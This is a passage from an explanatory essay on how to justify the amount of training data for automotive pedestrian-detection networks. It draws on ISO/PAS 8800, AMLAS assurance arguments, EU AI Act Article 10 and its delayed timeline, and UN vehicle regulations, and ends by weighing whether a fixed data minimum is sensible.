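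### From a safety requirement to a dataset requirement

The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 runs from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks whether the data meet the written requirements, and validation checks whether they suit their purpose. A dataset can pass verification and still be too small if the requirements were too weak.

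Hawkins, whose traffic-sign example follows this lifecycle, lists what the specification makes mandatory. Developers have to analyse how the data could cause a violation of a safety requirement, write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate it, and keep each dataset requirement traceable to the AI safety requirements. For a pedestrian detector, the chain might look like this:

1. The car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses an unlit country road.
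2. At 70 km/h, the detector must therefore find anyone in the car's path before the distance falls to 34 metres, in the dark as well as by day.
3. The safety analysis finds two ways the data could undermine this. The set may contain too few people at that distance in the dark, and annotators may draw poor boxes around figures they can barely see.
4. The team requires a minimum number of night clips with pedestrians 30 to 60 metres away, and a second annotator for dark images.

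The minimum in the last step needs a number, and nothing in the earlier steps supplies one.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe four methods for the safety analysis. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data, and might reveal that it has no wheelchair users, less night driving than planned, or wrong bounding boxes. A fault tree starts with a hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, and works back to possible causes in the dataset. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a possible defect, such as skipped labels, and works forward to its consequences. System-theoretic process analysis looks for hazards that come from interactions, for instance when the car moves to a new city and the data no longer match its surroundings. These methods are good for finding what kind of data is missing but much less helpful for deciding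 how much to add. HAZOP in particular is qualitative and depends on expert judgement.

ISO/PAS 8800 also defines properties for the data, including accuracy, completeness, independence and representativeness. Abbaspour and colleagues checked how well public driving datasets document them. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset document integrity and traceability explicitly, but accuracy, completeness and representativeness only partly, because they report no audited label error rates and no coverage targets. Abbaspour and colleagues found no evidence that the training and test data in nuScenes and Waymo are independent. They also cite a study of mapping networks which found that the training and test data in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, cover the same places. The networks performed significantly worse once the researchers separated the locations.

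So a team that trains on a public dataset can't rely on the dataset's documentation for the properties that matter most in deciding how much data is needed.

### The argument structure in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides safety assurance into six stages, from defining the system's context to deployment, and produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to Borg and colleagues, who applied it to SMIRK. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have also used it in healthcare and aerospace.

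The argument about data is a tree of claims:

- The data used to develop and verify the network are sufficient.
  - The data requirements are strong enough to make a safe network possible. A justification report supports this claim.
  - The data meet those requirements. Separate checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance support this claim.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) acknowledges that data alone cannot guarantee safety, which also depends heavily on the model and its training. This is why the wording is "make a safe network possible".

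The number of images belongs in the justification report. The guidance suggests expert review and statistical analysis for this report but gives no formula for the number. Paterson and colleagues likewise call for a "sufficient number" of samples in each class without saying how many are sufficient.

The guidance gives a road-sign example with 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and occlusion. With one sign per image, 10,000 images would leave at least 41 percent of the combinations without an example. According to the guidance, most practical systems will have such gaps, and the team must identify them and explain why they are not a problem, which is harder than counting images.

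It also gives a reason to consider labels when deciding how much data is needed and how to choose it. In a study of retinal images, one model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote. A team that measures its network against careless labels could misjudge how much more data it needs.

### What a check for 10,000 images verifies

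Abbaspour and colleagues show how engineers turn such requirements into tests. One of their sample requirements is that the training and validation data for a segmentation network contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated.

They test it with equivalence classes, a method from ordinary software testing that groups inputs expected to give the same result. A dataset of 11,000 annotated images passes. One with 9,000 images fails, and so does one with 11,000 images of which only 9,500 have annotations.

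This check is useful because, in the last case, it reveals 1,500 images that the annotation process missed. But it doesn't test what the images show. A car that records ten frames a second collects 10,000 images in less than 17 minutes, so images from one drive through a sunny suburb could pass. If the drive consists of 100-frame clips and frames within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, those images give an estimate of an average about as precise as 200 independent images would.

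Their other sample requirements have similar limits. One is a minimum of 2,200 frames of real-world test data. If these frames were independent and the network failed on none of them, the team could conclude that it fails on fewer than about one frame in 730. If they came from 22 clips, the team could conclude only that it fails on fewer than about one clip in eight.

Another requirement concerns pedestrians who are up to 70 percent hidden. The test rejects samples above that limit, but it would pass a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible. It would also reject a sample in which only a pedestrian's leg shows behind a parked van, although a car should brake for that person too.

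Abbaspour and colleagues recognize that the number of images needs support. In their worked case, reviewers have to ensure that 10,000 images are "statistically adequate to characterize the target ODD". They give no method for deciding this, so a reviewer has little basis for judging whether 10,000 is enough.

### An argument that 10,000 is enough

A team could support the number with an argument in the style of AMLAS, using the measurements from earlier sections. The top claim would be that 10,000 images from a named source are enough for a named network to meet its safety requirements within its design domain. It rests on these claims:

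| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The target score is the right one | A hazard analysis, and a calculation that links the score to the distance at which the car must detect people |
| The network reaches the target in every listed condition | A learning curve for each condition, from several training runs, scored on separate clips |
| The images contain the conditions that matter | Counts of separate clips for each condition, and random drives that look for conditions missing from the list |
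| The images are not mostly near-copies | The number of clips, places and days they come from |
| The labels are accurate enough | Independent relabelling of a random sample |
| More images from the same source would change little | Differences in output, for each condition, between networks trained on part of the data and on all of it |
| The number still applies | A new assessment after any change of camera, network or operating area |

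Some of this evidence takes little effort to gather. If reviewers relabel 300 randomly chosen objects and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the labels are wrong. The learning curves take more effort because they require several training runs, but they need no new images beyond a good validation set.

The team can also learn from a failed argument which data it lacks. Suppose 2 percent of the 10,000 images show pedestrians at night, and each clip supplied 20 frames. Those 200 images then come from only ten clips. The learning curve for night would probably still be falling, so the team would know to buy night clips instead of another 10,000 images across all conditions. In an easy condition, the curve may have flattened at 3,000 images, and the team could have stopped sooner.

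### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place where the system will operate, so a developer could hardly justify training a detector for Oslo only on data from Phoenix. Providers must assess how much data they need, as the article does not specify an amount.

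The requirement therefore depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, and there is little official guidance on that yet. The Act relies on harmonised standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

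This delay is one reason the rules for high-risk systems will apply later than planned. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, also cites the slow creation of national authorities and conformity checks. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Article 10 is therefore not yet binding on anyone as of December 2026.

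### Why Article 10 reaches cars only indirectly

For products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. The vehicle type-approval laws, under which authorities approve a car model before its sale, are in Section B. Most of the Act, including Article 10, does not apply directly to products under these laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under the type-approval laws.

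Manufacturers of type-approved cars will have to meet data requirements like those of Article 10 only once the Commission writes them into vehicle law. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary from a European transport partnership, is therefore misleading about these cars when it gives vehicle safety components as an example of products with obligations from August 2028.

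The summary's other example, traffic management infrastructure, falls under Annex III. A network that detects pedestrians for traffic lights could therefore come under Article 10 in December 2027, while the same network in a car would not.

The Omnibus left cars in Section B, so they are no closer to being subject to Article 10. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery was moved there too because applying two laws together might lead to overlaps. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automatic emergency braking clearly has that purpose, but a camera function that only makes parking more convenient does not.

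### Type approval and the United Nations rules

The rules that bind carmakers concern the vehicle's behaviour. United Nations Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. It requires, for example, that a car travelling at up to 60 km/h avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety processes. The regulation sets no minimum for training data, and a manufacturer could in principle comply without machine learning.

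The United Nations' guidelines for assessing automated driving systems combine audits, simulation, track tests, tests on public roads and monitoring after sale, and use a catalogue of scenarios. The UN's work on a general regulation for automated driving is based on the same approach.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives one fatality per ten million hours of operation as an indicative limit for bringing a system to market. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 km/h. A manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that the risk is acceptable.

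A regulator who tests behaviour doesn't need to know how many images the network was trained on. But a modest set of track tests covers few conditions, and a network can pass them all while failing on people or scenes the tests leave out. It makes sense to include questions about the training data in the audit, because the answers can reveal such gaps before they cause a crash.

### Should there be a fixed minimum?

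Supporters of a fixed minimum can argue that it is easy to audit. An inspector can count images in an afternoon, and a carmaker can compare two suppliers' offers. An assurance argument takes expertise to judge, and a team under pressure can usually find a reason why its existing data are enough. A fixed number leaves less room for such reasoning, and it would at least stop anyone from training a safety function on a few hundred images.

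But the easiest way to meet a minimum number of images is to record more frames of the same streets, which adds little. A minimum would also penalise careful selection. A rule that required 1,000 clips would have ruled out the 180 selected clips that did just as well in Dimlioglu and colleagues' planning experiment.

No single minimum amount of training data can suit every network and task. A minimum high enough for the hardest task would waste money on most others, and a lower one would give false assurance on hard tasks. Teams might also treat the minimum as a target and stop collecting data once they reach it.

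Fixed numbers are much easier to justify for test data, because the required amount does not depend on the network. For training data, it makes more sense to fix the method and let the number vary. A carmaker could require its supplier to deliver a learning curve for each condition, a minimum number of separate clips in each, and a new assessment whenever the camera or the network changes.
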